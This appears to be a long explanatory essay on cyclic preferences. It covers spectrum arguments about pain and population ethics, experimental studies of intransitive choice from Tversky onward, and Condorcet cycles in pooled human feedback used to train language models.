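The philosopher Michael Huemer imagines 100 pains, E1 to E100, each twice as long and slightly less intense than the one before. E1 is a year of torture, and E100 is 2⁹⁹ years of barely noticeable discomfort. Someone who accepts the cycle thinks that each pain is worse than the one before it, but that E1 is worse than E100. Huemer then compares the bundle of all the odd-numbered pains with the bundle of all the even-numbered ones.

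| Start with | Replace each pain with a worse one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The odd-numbered pains | E1 with E2, E3 with E4, …, E99 with E100 | The even-numbered pains are worse |
| The even-numbered pains | E2 with E3, E4 with E5, …, E100 with E1 | The odd-numbered pains are worse |

The premise behind both rows is *dominance*, which means that if we replace every part of a bundle with something worse, the whole bundle gets worse. Each bundle would then have to be worse than the other, which is impossible.

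A defender of Temkin would have to deny dominance. She could say that how bad E1 is depends on whether the alternative is E2 or E100, so comparisons between the parts don't settle how the bundles compare. This reply is consistent, but its drawback is that each replacement can be a change for the worse even though the overall change is not.

If we give each pain to a different person, the defender has another reply. Suppose fifty people have the odd-numbered pains, and we make both sets of replacements. Everyone is worse off after each set, but the fifty people end up with the original collection of pains, distributed differently among them. To get a contradiction, we now have to assume that two outcomes with the same pains in different people are equally good, and that equally good outcomes compare in the same way with everything else. Temkin already doubts the second assumption. Huemer's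 own version doesn't need it because the two lists of even-numbered pains describe the same bundle.

Dominance seems at least as secure as any single step in the spectrum, so this argument is a stronger objection to the cycle than Nebel's.

### Steps where neither option is better

Someone convinced by these arguments still has to say which comparison is wrong. Handfield suspects claim 1, because it covers every pair of neighbours in the series, while claim 3 concerns one stark contrast. He also thinks claim 1 can fail without any step going in the opposite direction, since neighbours could be *incommensurable*, which in his sense means that neither is better and they are not equally good.

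His series has twelve pains, from a month of excruciating torture to many years of a mosquito bite. He imagines a subject who usually prefers the shorter, more intense pain to its milder neighbour, and who also prefers the mosquito bite to the torture. But the subject hesitates between years of migraine and a shorter period of bad flu. Whichever he has, he won't swap it for the other. Adding a small payment to either option doesn't change his mind, so he can't think they are equally good, because then any bonus would make him choose the option that came with it.

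One incommensurable pair isn't enough to save transitivity. The pains run from 1 (torture) to 12 (the mosquito bite), with flu at 8 and migraine at 9. If 8 and 9 were the only incommensurable pair, then 9 would be better than 10, 10 better than 11, 11 better than 12, 12 better than 1, and so on up to 7 being better than 8. By transitivity, 9 would be better than 8, so the two would not be incommensurable. If another adjacent pair is also incommensurable, no chain of "better than" connects the two members of either pair, and the contradiction disappears.

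Handfield's subject can also choose sensibly from the whole series. If the second gap is between pains 3 and 4, for example, then nothing is better than pain 4 or pain 9, and he can pick either. When he already has one of the options, he exchanges it only for a strictly better one, a rule called *status quo maintenance*. The rule prevents him from swapping between incommensurable options until he has one that is worse than the one he started with.

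The remaining puzzle is why the steps seem so clear. People usually hesitate or disagree when they compare things that are hard to rank, such as Bach's genius and Einstein's, but in a spectrum argument most people lean the same way at every step.

### Almost better

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, treat incommensurability as a matter of degree. They assume there may be several reasonable ways of weighing quality against quantity, each of which ranks all the options transitively. One option is *better* than another if every reasonable ranking puts it higher, and *almost better* if nearly all of them do, but not all.

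Here is their example with four populations, numbered from the smallest and best-off to the largest and worst-off. For now, two out of three rankings count as "nearly all".

| Place | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Worst | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Population 2 is above population 1 in rankings 1 and 2, population 3 is above population 2 in rankings 1 and 3, and population 4 is above population 3 in rankings 2 and 3. Each population is almost better than the one before it because it is higher in two of the three rankings. But population 1 is above population 4 in all three rankings, so it is better than population 4. Unlike "better", then, "almost better" allows cycles.

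Adding options to the same construction raises the share of rankings in which each step holds above two-thirds, which may seem a weak standard for "almost". With *n* options, each step holds in (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1) of the rankings, and all the rankings still put the first option above the last. With eleven options, each step holds in 90% of the rankings and the conclusion holds in none. Exactly one of the ten steps fails in each ranking, and it is a different step each time.

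Hájek and Rabinowicz illustrate the rankings with four populations whose members spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G or the local army band. All three rankers agree that real music gives way to muzak somewhere in this series, and that no number of additional listeners can make up for that loss. Each places the loss at a different step, so two of the three approve of any given step, but all three prefer the first population to the last.

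Someone who confuses "almost better" with "better" makes only a small mistake at each step, always in the same direction. A simple appeal to incommensurability lacks this explanation. The drawback is that if the rankings are transitive and complete, each has a threshold where a slight loss of quality outweighs any gain in numbers. Pummer's hypersensitivity therefore remains, though its location differs between rankings.

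Nebel's mixed series creates another difficulty for incommensurability. He thinks that if x is bad, y is not, and the two are comparable, then x is worse than y. Suppose the first life in his series is bad and the second is either worse than the first or incommensurable with it. If the second life weren't bad, it would be better than the first, which contradicts the supposition. So the second is bad too. Repeating this reasoning along the series implies that the last life is bad, though it seemed good.

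Hájek and Rabinowicz's model suggests a reply. Suppose a life is bad if every reasonable ranking puts it below a neutral life. Then the first life could be bad while the second is not, because most rankings but not all put the second below neutral. But the second need not be above the first in every ranking, so Nebel's principle fails on this definition, although its plausibility still needs explaining.

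### Vague steps

Nebel himself leans towards a different solution, that "better than" is vague. The previous section gave reasons why a spectrum argument is not an ordinary sorites. But Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that vagueness can still cause the problem, and constructs a case where it clearly does.

One pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. This relation is transitive. Suppose a series of pleasures starts with ecstasy, and each later pleasure is slightly less intense and twice as long as the one before. It seems that each pleasure outdoes its predecessor. If both are ecstatic, the later one is ecstatic for longer. If neither is, both are ecstatic for zero time. In both cases the later pleasure also has the greater total, provided it is more than half as intense as its predecessor.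 By transitivity, a barely noticeable pleasure at the end of the series would then outdo the ecstasy at the start, which is impossible because the barely noticeable pleasure is never ecstatic.

The reasoning does not account for a pair in which one pleasure is ecstatic and its successor is not. Because "ecstatic" is vague, it is not obvious where such a pair would occur. On *supervaluationism*, a popular theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. If there are twenty acceptable places to draw the boundary, a step that crosses one of them is still true on the other nineteen, so it is nearly true. But some step fails wherever the boundary is drawn, so the whole chain is not true on any of them.

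Temkin objects that spectrum arguments rely on clearly perceptible differences, and that people find each comparison clear rather than borderline. Thomas replies that the same is true of "outdoes", where vagueness is undeniably involved. He does not conclude that vagueness explains every spectrum argument, and he leaves open whether it is the best account of pleasure. Handfield worries instead that one of two similar pains could be definitely worse than the other even if both are borderline cases of "awful".

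This view uses arithmetic close to that of "almost better", but the two accounts interpret it differently. Hájek and Rabinowicz count reasonable preferences, so a person who rejects a step may be entirely right to prefer what she does. Supervaluationists instead count ways of making a word precise, and they can say that either one option must be better or the two must be equally good, even when it is indeterminate which of these is true.

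### Distrusting the intuitions

A *debunking* explanation is meant to show that a judgment would seem right to us whether or not it was true. The two main ones support opposite repairs.

Voorhoeve thinks people approve the steps because of the similarity shortcut. The comparison of agony with a hangnail does not depend on that shortcut, because the difference in intensity is too large to ignore. On his account, we should keep claim 3 and doubt claim 1.

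The other explanation is that we misjudge the comparison between the two ends. Pummer lists Huemer, John Broome and Alastair Norcross among those who think that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Huemer suggests that people judge how bad something is by how strongly they recoil from it. A billion years of discomfort does not feel a thousand times worse than a million years, even if it is. On this view, people underestimate mild pain more the longer it lasts, so we should keep our judgments about each step and accept that enough hangnail pain is worse than a year of agony.

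Handfield shares these doubts about enormous durations, but he thinks the problem remains. His series needs only one specific comparison, between a month of torture and many years of a mosquito bite, rather than the claim that *no* length of mild discomfort is worse than torture. He considers the specific judgment more secure than claim 1. However, his series has larger steps, such as the one from a bee sting to a mosquito bite, which may make some of them less convincing.

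Temkin rejects both debunking explanations, and neither is complete. Voorhoeve's shortcut can't account for people who weigh both differences carefully and still approve each step. Huemer's explanation shows that our feelings are a poor guide to how bad a million years of a hangnail is, but not how bad it really is. Horta thinks that spectrum arguments show that our intuitions are inconsistent, and that this gives us a reason to doubt whether they track moral facts that exist independently of us.

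### What each answer implies for a set of comparisons

In the eleven-option chain, 60% of judgments favour each response over the one before it, and 90% favour x0 over x10. If we read each majority as a claim about which response is better, the answers differ on which claims are mistaken.

| Answer | The ten steps | x0 over x10 |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially Comparative View, or Muñoz's rules | All correct | Correct |
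| Voorhoeve's shortcut | At least one is wrong, possibly many | Correct |
| Doubts about large numbers | All correct | Wrong |
| Handfield's incommensurability | In at least two, neither option is better | Correct |
| Hájek and Rabinowicz | At least two are only "almost better" | Correct |
| Vagueness | At least two are borderline | Correct |

Many datasets could not record the last three answers. If a labeler has to pick one of two responses, "neither is better" becomes a preference for one of them, and "almost better" looks the same as "better". Allowing ties would not fully solve this, because incommensurable options are not equally good.

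The size of the majorities doesn't settle the matter either. Reversing any one majority breaks the cycle, whether it is a step or the comparison of the ends. Reversing a step goes against 60% of the judgments about that pair, while reversing the comparison of the ends goes against 90%. That favours giving up a step if the judges' errors are independent. But if nearly everyone underestimates large numbers, a 90% majority may only reflect how common that mistake is.

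## How often do one person's choices form a cycle?

When researchers offer people options designed to produce cycles, about a quarter to a half of the people make choices that cyclic preferences explain better than transitive ones. The range is wide because people often answer the same question differently at different times, and inconsistent answers can form a cycle by accident. Much of the research since 1969 has been an argument about how to tell these accidental cycles from real ones.

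### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles. He listed seven earlier experiments that had tested weak stochastic transitivity and found no significant violation. He then built five gambles, each paying a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
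| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring discs looked almost the same, while a 25-cent difference in the prize was easy to see. Tversky therefore expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours, and the better chance of winning when they were further apart.

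He called this kind of rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. A person following it decides by the more important attribute only if the options differ on it by more than a threshold, as the employer did when choosing between Ann, Ben and Carla.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight who mostly took the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

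One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. This cycle is like a short version of the eleven-option chain, with larger majorities at each step. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them.

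Another participant described the rule almost exactly. He took the higher prize when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky kept the 15 students who seemed likely to cycle and adjusted the applicants' scores to suit each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of the triples (sets of three applicants) were intransitive. But he asked about each pair only three times, so by his calculation about 20% would have been intransitive even if these students had satisfied weak stochastic transitivity.

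### How noise can imitate a cycle

Suppose a person is indifferent between three options and picks at random whenever we ask. We ask about each pair 21 times and note which option wins more often. The three results can come out in eight equally likely ways, and two of those are cycles. So an indifferent person has a one in four chance of seeming to have cyclic preferences. Asking more times doesn't help if she is exactly indifferent, but it does if she has even a slight preference.

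A test therefore has to determine whether the violations are larger than noise would produce. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had compared his results with the wrong statistical distribution. With their correction, only one of the eight participants had significant violations. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) used a more accurate method and found significant violations for three of the eight.

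Random choices should produce equal numbers of cycles in each direction. Tversky's participants produced cycles only in the direction he had predicted, so indifference is a poor explanation of his results. The cycles could still arise, however, if a person had different transitive rankings on different days.

### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues test whether people choose like the adviser who always picked the nearest meeting place. They check whether people's choices meet a condition that any mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy.

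Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". On any one occasion, a transitive ranking can make at most two of them true. Averaged over many occasions, their probabilities can therefore add up to no more than 2:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2.$$

The condition is called the *triangle inequality* and is usually written as P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, which is equivalent when people must pick one option. With up to five options, if every triple satisfies the inequality in both directions around the loop, some mixture of transitive rankings fits the choice probabilities exactly.

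Choices can satisfy one of the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity while violating the other, as the example of the two advisers in the first section shows. In the third row of this table, A, B and C are gambles a, d and e.

| Person | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | Violated | Satisfied |
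| Second adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.10 | Satisfied | Violated |
| Tversky's participant 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.35 | Violated | Violated |

The same reasoning applies to longer loops. A transitive ranking can agree with at most ten of the eleven comparisons in the eleven-option chain, so the limit is 10. The chain's total is only (10 × 0.6) + 0.9 = 6.9, so a single judge who switches between transitive rankings could produce these choices.

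Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 sets of choices pooled across participants. Twelve fell outside the test's limits, but only four of these violations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Pooled choices are weak evidence about any one person, but when Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight participants individually, it fitted at most two of them poorly. They also repeated his experiment with 18 people. Ranyard and colleagues report that, in the original analysis of that repeat, even weak stochastic transitivity fitted all 18.

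Passing the test does not prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Someone could always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but choose so carelessly that she picks the option she prefers only 60% of the time. Her total would be 1.8, well within the limit, so she would pass despite her cyclic preferences.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are cyclic either. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe a person who always prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but sometimes chooses the wrong option by mistake. She does this 5% of the time on each of the first two pairs and 25% of the time on the last. She therefore chooses A over B with probability 0.95, B over C with probability 0.95, and C over A with probability 0.25. These add up to 2.15, which violates the triangle inequality's limit of 2 even though her preferences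 contain no cycle.

### Errors, replications and dice

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum separates the two possibilities with "true and error" models. They assume that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a session but may change them between sessions, and that each pair of options has its own error rate. Such a model can allow for cyclic preferences and estimate how common they are.

The results have been mixed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recount that Birnbaum and Schmidt found violations of transitivity in choices under uncertainty in 2008, but only among a few participants. Experiments on a different set of gambles were also inconsistent. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported cycles in 1991. Two years later, Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the experiment and could not rule out transitive preferences with random errors, though this explanation required error rates above 25% in some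 cases. Starmer and Sugden then ran the experiment again and found the original pattern of cycles.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018) tried another design, based on dice that beat one another in a circle. For example, suppose three dice have these numbers, each appearing on two faces:

- Die A has 2, 4 and 9.
- Die B has 1, 6 and 8.
- Die C has 3, 5 and 7.

Three dice, A, B and C, each have an average roll of 5, and the higher roll wins. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Someone who picks whichever option is likelier to beat the other will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna offered people simple lotteries built on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference.

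Birnbaum objected that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality could separate cycles from a mixture of changing preferences and errors. When he reanalysed the data with his own model, he still found significant violations of transitivity, though they did not fit Butler and Pogrebna's explanation. In a later analysis using his method, 7 of the 22 participants showed cyclic preferences at least part of the time, which makes it harder to attribute all the earlier results to error.

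### Do people hesitate when they cycle?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues study the problem using response times. People tend to take longer over a choice when they are close to indifferent, and they also make the most mistakes in these choices. If cycles came mainly from mistakes, most cycles should include at least one slow choice.

They tested this on two existing datasets. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro had asked 60 people to each make 960 choices between lotteries over four sessions. Kalenscher and colleagues had asked 30 people to each make 200 choices between five lotteries while lying in a brain scanner. A choice counts as fast if the person's average time for that pair was below their median time over all choices.

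In the larger dataset, people violated weak stochastic transitivity in 20.56% of possible cycles, and every choice was fast in 54.38% of those violations. In the smaller dataset, people violated it in 15.42% of possible cycles, and every choice was fast in 90.25% of those violations. If speed were unrelated to cycling, we would expect every choice to be fast in only about one in eight three-choice cycles.

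This comparison is only suggestive, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also derive a stricter test. It assumes that whenever a person compares A with B, her mind produces a number, which is positive if she favours A at that moment and negative if she favours B. The number varies from one occasion to the next, and its average is her underlying preference. The further the number is from zero, the faster she answers.

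The option she chooses more often may not be the one that average favors. Suppose the number is +1 on 60% of occasions and −2 on the other 40%. She chooses A more often, but the average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so her underlying preference is for B. Her response times would reveal the mismatch, because she would choose B faster than A.

The test looks at every possible time limit t and requires that

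$$P(A \text{ chosen within } t) \ge P(B \text{ chosen within } t).$$

If this holds at every limit, and strictly at some limit, she prefers A. The argument has three steps.

- Choices within a time limit are the ones in which the number, V, was at least some distance s from zero. The condition therefore means that V is above s at least as often as it is below −s, for every distance s.
- The average of V can be written as

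$$E[V] = \int_0^\infty \big(P(V > s) - P(V < -s)\big)\,ds.$$

- The quantity inside the integral is never negative, so the average can't be negative either. If the quantity is positive over some range of distances, so is the average.

The test works for any distribution of noise that averages to zero. It also allows for someone who switches between rankings, provided that each ranking comes from a set of scores. Her average preference for A over B is then A's average score minus B's average score, and differences between average scores can't form a cycle.

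The response-time test distinguishes between similar cycles in two people from the brain-scanner study. Participant 26 chose a $500 lottery over a $475 one 55% of the time, the $475 lottery over a $450 one 80% of the time, and the $450 lottery over the $500 one 60% of the time. The lotteries with smaller prizes had higher chances of winning. Her majority choices form a cycle, but the last comparison fails the test, so her underlying preferences may be transitive. Participant 27 had a similar cycle among the $400, $425 and $450 lotteries, with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%. All three comparisons pass the test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues classify this cycle as genuine.

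The table gives their overall results, averaged over participants.

| | 60-person dataset | 30-person dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles in which the test settles every comparison | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Share of those that are genuine violations | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Lowest and highest share for one person | 2.25% and 40% | 0% and 50% |

The second row leaves out every cycle containing a comparison that the test could not settle. Genuine violations make up roughly 4% of all possible cycles in the larger dataset and 6% to 8% in the smaller one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues rightly treat their count as a lower limit, since some of the unsettled cycles may be genuine too.

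They also call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. The proof is about a person's true choice probabilities and response times, and 20 choices give only a rough estimate of them. Participant 27 chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one 12 times out of 20, but a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. The procedure checks whether the estimated curves stay on one side of zero, but doesn't account for this kind of chance result. Even someone who chose at random would sometimes pass the test, and a quarter of the triples it settled for her would be cycles.

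Stronger evidence against luck is that the same cycles recur. In 48 cases, the test settled all three comparisons in a cycle from the larger dataset, and in 28 of those it found the same cycle in the same direction. Someone choosing at random would have a one in eight chance of reproducing each cycle.

### Small trade-offs that don't add up

In that cycle, people twice accepted $1.27 less in exchange for an extra 1/24 chance of winning. But when offered both changes at once, they chose the extra $2.54 over the extra 2/24 chance. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find that the most frequent cycles in both datasets tend to have this form. In a common example from the brain-scanner study, people three times gave up 3 points of their chance of winning for another $25, then gave up $75 to get the 9 points back.

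Each small exchange seems worth making, but when people compare the first and last options directly, they prefer the first. Spectrum arguments have the same structure, although here the stakes are a few dollars instead of years of agony. The first and last options are also close enough for people to picture both, so doubts about very large numbers can't explain the result.

It is harder to say whether these people ignore small differences, as Voorhoeve's explanation of the pain argument suggests, or weigh them and still cycle. Ranyard and colleagues compared the two accounts on Tversky's data and four replications. If people ignore differences below a threshold, their choices should change abruptly once two gambles are far enough apart, whereas weighing both differences could make their choices change gradually with distance.

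In the gradual model, the log-odds of choosing the larger prize change by the same amount with each extra step between the gambles. For the participant described earlier, who chose gamble e over gamble a 85% of the time, the best-fitting log-odds start at 1.54 for neighbouring gambles and fall by 0.98 with each further step.

| Steps apart | Chose the larger prize | Gradual model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
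| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger prize would become *more* popular as the gambles got further apart. Instead, the preference weakens and then reverses.

Across the five experiments, the evidence strongly favoured a cyclic version of the gradual model for 31 people and of the threshold model for four. For another six, it supported cycles but did not clearly favour either model. So most of the people who cycled seem to have taken both differences into account. This counts against the idea that cycles always come from overlooking something, though it doesn't show that these people's choices were sound.

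Tversky had already shown that a person's choices can form a cycle even when the person weighs every attribute. Instead of scoring each option separately, a person may compare the options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitivity only if the weight of a difference is exactly proportional to its size. He expected people to use this method more when they see the information one attribute at a time, and to score whole options when they see one option at a time.

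*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one a preregistered replication, in which people's choices were much more often transitive when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole. The experiments found violations of transitivity using the statistical method recommended by Regenwetter and colleagues.

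### What rate does the evidence support?

Estimates vary with the method, even for the same people. Models with cycles best describe 7 of the 30 people in the brain-scanner study according to an analysis by Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, but 14 and 16 according to two analyses by Ranyard and colleagues.

Ranyard and colleagues also made the broadest comparison, across five experiments with 116 participants. Tversky and another researcher had screened out 26 of them before the main experiments, which left 90. For 42 of the 90, the best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity, the triangle inequality or both. For 44 it was transitive, and for the other four no model with a fixed pattern did best. The 42 are about 47% of the 90, or 36% of all 116 if we assume that none of the 26 would have cycled.

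Some people are more prone to cycles than others. In four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues used people's earlier choices to predict who would cycle. They found strong support for cyclic models in 20 of the 29 people they expected to cycle, but in only 5 of the 31 they did not expect to. A difference this large would be surprising if the cycles were accidental.

How often people cycle also depends on the options. Tversky gave 36 new students three versions of his gambles and counted how many met the standard he had used to select likely cyclers. With the original gambles, 13 did. When he doubled the gaps in probability, the number fell to 6, presumably because the gaps became harder to disregard. When he instead cut the gaps between prizes from 25 cents to 10, it fell to 8. To produce a cycle, the larger prize has to seem worth the lower probability between neighboring gambles, but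 not between the first and last.

Most possible cycles may be rare, even in a set of options built to produce cycles. In the brain-scanner study, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that at least half of the possible cycles had no violations of weak stochastic transitivity, while 80% of participants violated it along one particular cycle. The average of 15.42% hides this difference and would have changed with other lotteries.

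A person's choices can also contain a serious contradiction when few triples are cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who compares objects numbered 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If she prefers object 0 to object 2, there is one cyclic triple. If she instead prefers object 0 to object 101, there are 100, though she has reversed only one comparison. If judges in the eleven-option chain also prefer the later response in all 44 pairs the example leaves open, only 9 of the 165 possible triples are cyclic, or about 5%, because each cyclic triple must include both x0 and x10. A sample of random triples would usually miss the conflict between the choices along the chain and the choice between its ends.

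If options are designed in Tversky's way, we can reasonably expect roughly a third of people to show cycles, with a plausible range of perhaps a quarter to a half. These experiments can't give a rate for options not designed to produce cycles. That rate is probably lower, since the seven earlier studies Tversky listed found no significant violations of transitivity, and later work on choices between medical treatments and between potential sexual partners has found less robust evidence of cycles than work on gambles.

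## Can consistent judges produce a cycle when their answers are pooled?

The cycles in the previous section came from individual people. Feedback for training a language model usually comes from many people, and their pooled answers can form a cycle even when each person has a consistent ranking, as with Condorcet's three judges.

The eleven-option chain could come from such a panel. Suppose ten judges each rank all eleven responses. One of them ranks x10 first, then x9, and so on down to x0, so she approves of all ten steps. The other nine put x0 above x10. Five of them reject four steps each and the other four reject five each, which makes 40 rejections, and these can be spread so that exactly four judges reject each step. Each step then wins 60% of the judgments, while x10 beats x0 only 10% of the time, because the judges disagree about which steps are improvements.

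Pooling the answers of consistent judges can produce a cycle, but the cycle's length limits how large its majorities can be. By the triangle inequality, the majorities in a cycle of three options can't all be larger than two-thirds. In a cycle of eleven, the limit is ten-elevenths, or about 91%. A long cycle can therefore have large majorities at every step even when every judge is consistent.

### How likely is a cycle under random rankings?

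The usual benchmark assumes that each judge picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Three options have six rankings, so three judges can answer in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each comparison needs at least two votes, or six in total. Each judge can supply at most two, so each must supply exactly two and reject a different comparison from the others. There are six ways to assign the rejections to the judges, and six more for the cycle in the opposite direction. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or about 5.6%. It rises towards 8.8% as the number of judges grows.

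If we instead assume that every way of dividing a large population among the six rankings is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is exactly 1/16, or 6.25%, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012).

### Why real electorates rarely cycle

Real voters produce far fewer cycles than these benchmarks suggest. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) analysed surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 1,730 people per election rated the parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The paper converted each person's ratings into a transitive ranking, so any cycle must come from pooling. It found cycles in 5 of 8,099 triples, or 0.06%. Only one election, Peru's presidential election of 2011, had a cycle that left no candidate who beat all the others. That cycle disappeared when the sample was weighted to correct for under-represented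 voters.

Their explanation is that voters disagree along shared dimensions, such as left and right. An example shows why this prevents cycles. Suppose judges compare a short, a medium and a long response, and each prefers responses closer to their own ideal length. Nobody ranks the medium one last, so anyone who prefers the short response to the medium one also prefers it to the long one. If a majority prefers short to medium, then short beats both others. Likewise, if a majority prefers long to medium, long beats both others. If neither majority exists, and there are no ties, medium beats both. One response always beats the other two, so there is no cycle.

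Real voters fit this pattern only roughly. In the Dutch election of 2017, about 80% of respondents ranked three leading parties this way, and fewer than 20% put the middle party last. Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to describe the ratings in most of the elections. A partly shared dimension seems to be enough to make cycles very rare.

Other collections of rankings show more cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) studies "elections" that include Formula 1 seasons and rankings of cities. Of these, 86% have an option that beats every other, and another 8% have one that at worst ties. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to some other option, so anyone who keeps moving from an option to one that beats it must eventually return to an earlier option. Among the city rankings, 35% are of this last kind.

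Actual ballots seem to be closer to the surveys. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) reports that only 18 of 1,079 elections lacked a group of candidates, one for each seat, who each beat everyone outside the group head-to-head. Without ties, such a group can be missing only if there is a cycle, but this count would miss a cycle entirely inside or outside the group. Cycles do sometimes occur in large electorates. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found one in a poll about whom Danes wanted as prime minister.

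Cycles are much easier to find when the "voters" measure different things. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of performance, including speed and length of output, as voters on which language model is better. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.06% of triples, because a single cycle was enough for a subject to count. But it does suggest that pooled feedback is more likely to contain cycles when judges separately prioritise accuracy, tone and length than when they all care mainly about accuracy, which gives them a shared dimension.

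### When the number of responses grows

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study when a scalar reward can represent pooled preferences. They require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. They prove that if no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. We have already seen that a cycle makes such scores impossible. If there is no cycle, some response loses to no other, so we can give it the highest score and repeat with the rest.

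They also prove that, without ties, any cycle contains a cycle of three. In the eleven-option chain, x1 beats x0 but x10 loses to x0, so some response must be the first in the chain to lose to x0. That response beats the one before it, which beats x0, so the three form a cycle.

Their main result about cycles is that they become almost certain as the number of responses to a single prompt grows. With *n* responses and a fixed panel of at least three labelers, they show that

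$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple argument shows why this holds for random rankings. Divide the responses into separate groups of three. With three labelers, each group has a 1/18 chance of being a cycle, independently of the other groups, so the chance that none of them is a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). For 30 responses, the chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 44%, and for 300 it is at least 99.7%. The expected share of triples that are cyclic stays at 1 in 18 throughout. With only four responses there are four possible triples, so the chance of a cycle is at most 4/18, or 22%.

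Completely random rankings are unrealistic, and Liu and colleagues extend the result to a model in which some responses tend to rank higher than others. Each response has a positive weight. A labeler builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time from those that remain, with probability proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many responses there are.

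This model is less hostile to scalar rewards than the theorem suggests. Write λ for a response's weight. The chance that a labeler ranks A above B is then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of each weight as the score. In the population as a whole, the response with the higher weight always wins the majority, so there are no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel often gets close comparisons wrong, and there are more and more close comparisons as more responses share the same range of weights. If we instead fix a set of responses with different weights and add labelers, the cycles disappear.

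Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough responses, a small panel's majorities will almost certainly contradict any set of scores on at least one pair. This is narrower than their conclusion that models trained on rewards will fail to represent human preferences, and they acknowledge that labelers usually rank only a few responses. A cycle would persist in a large population only if groups of judges had different priorities, as in Condorcet's example, and their model of judges has no such groups.

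### Telling a cycle from a small sample

Ordinary feedback has the same problem when panels are small. Suppose that, in the whole population, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and Bradley–Terry holds exactly, so A beats C about 69% of the time. The population's majority preferences contain no cycle, but if we ask a separate small panel of randomly chosen people about each pair, the panel majorities will sometimes form one by chance.

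| Judgments per pair | Chance of an apparent cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 11 | about 10% |
| 51 | under 1% |

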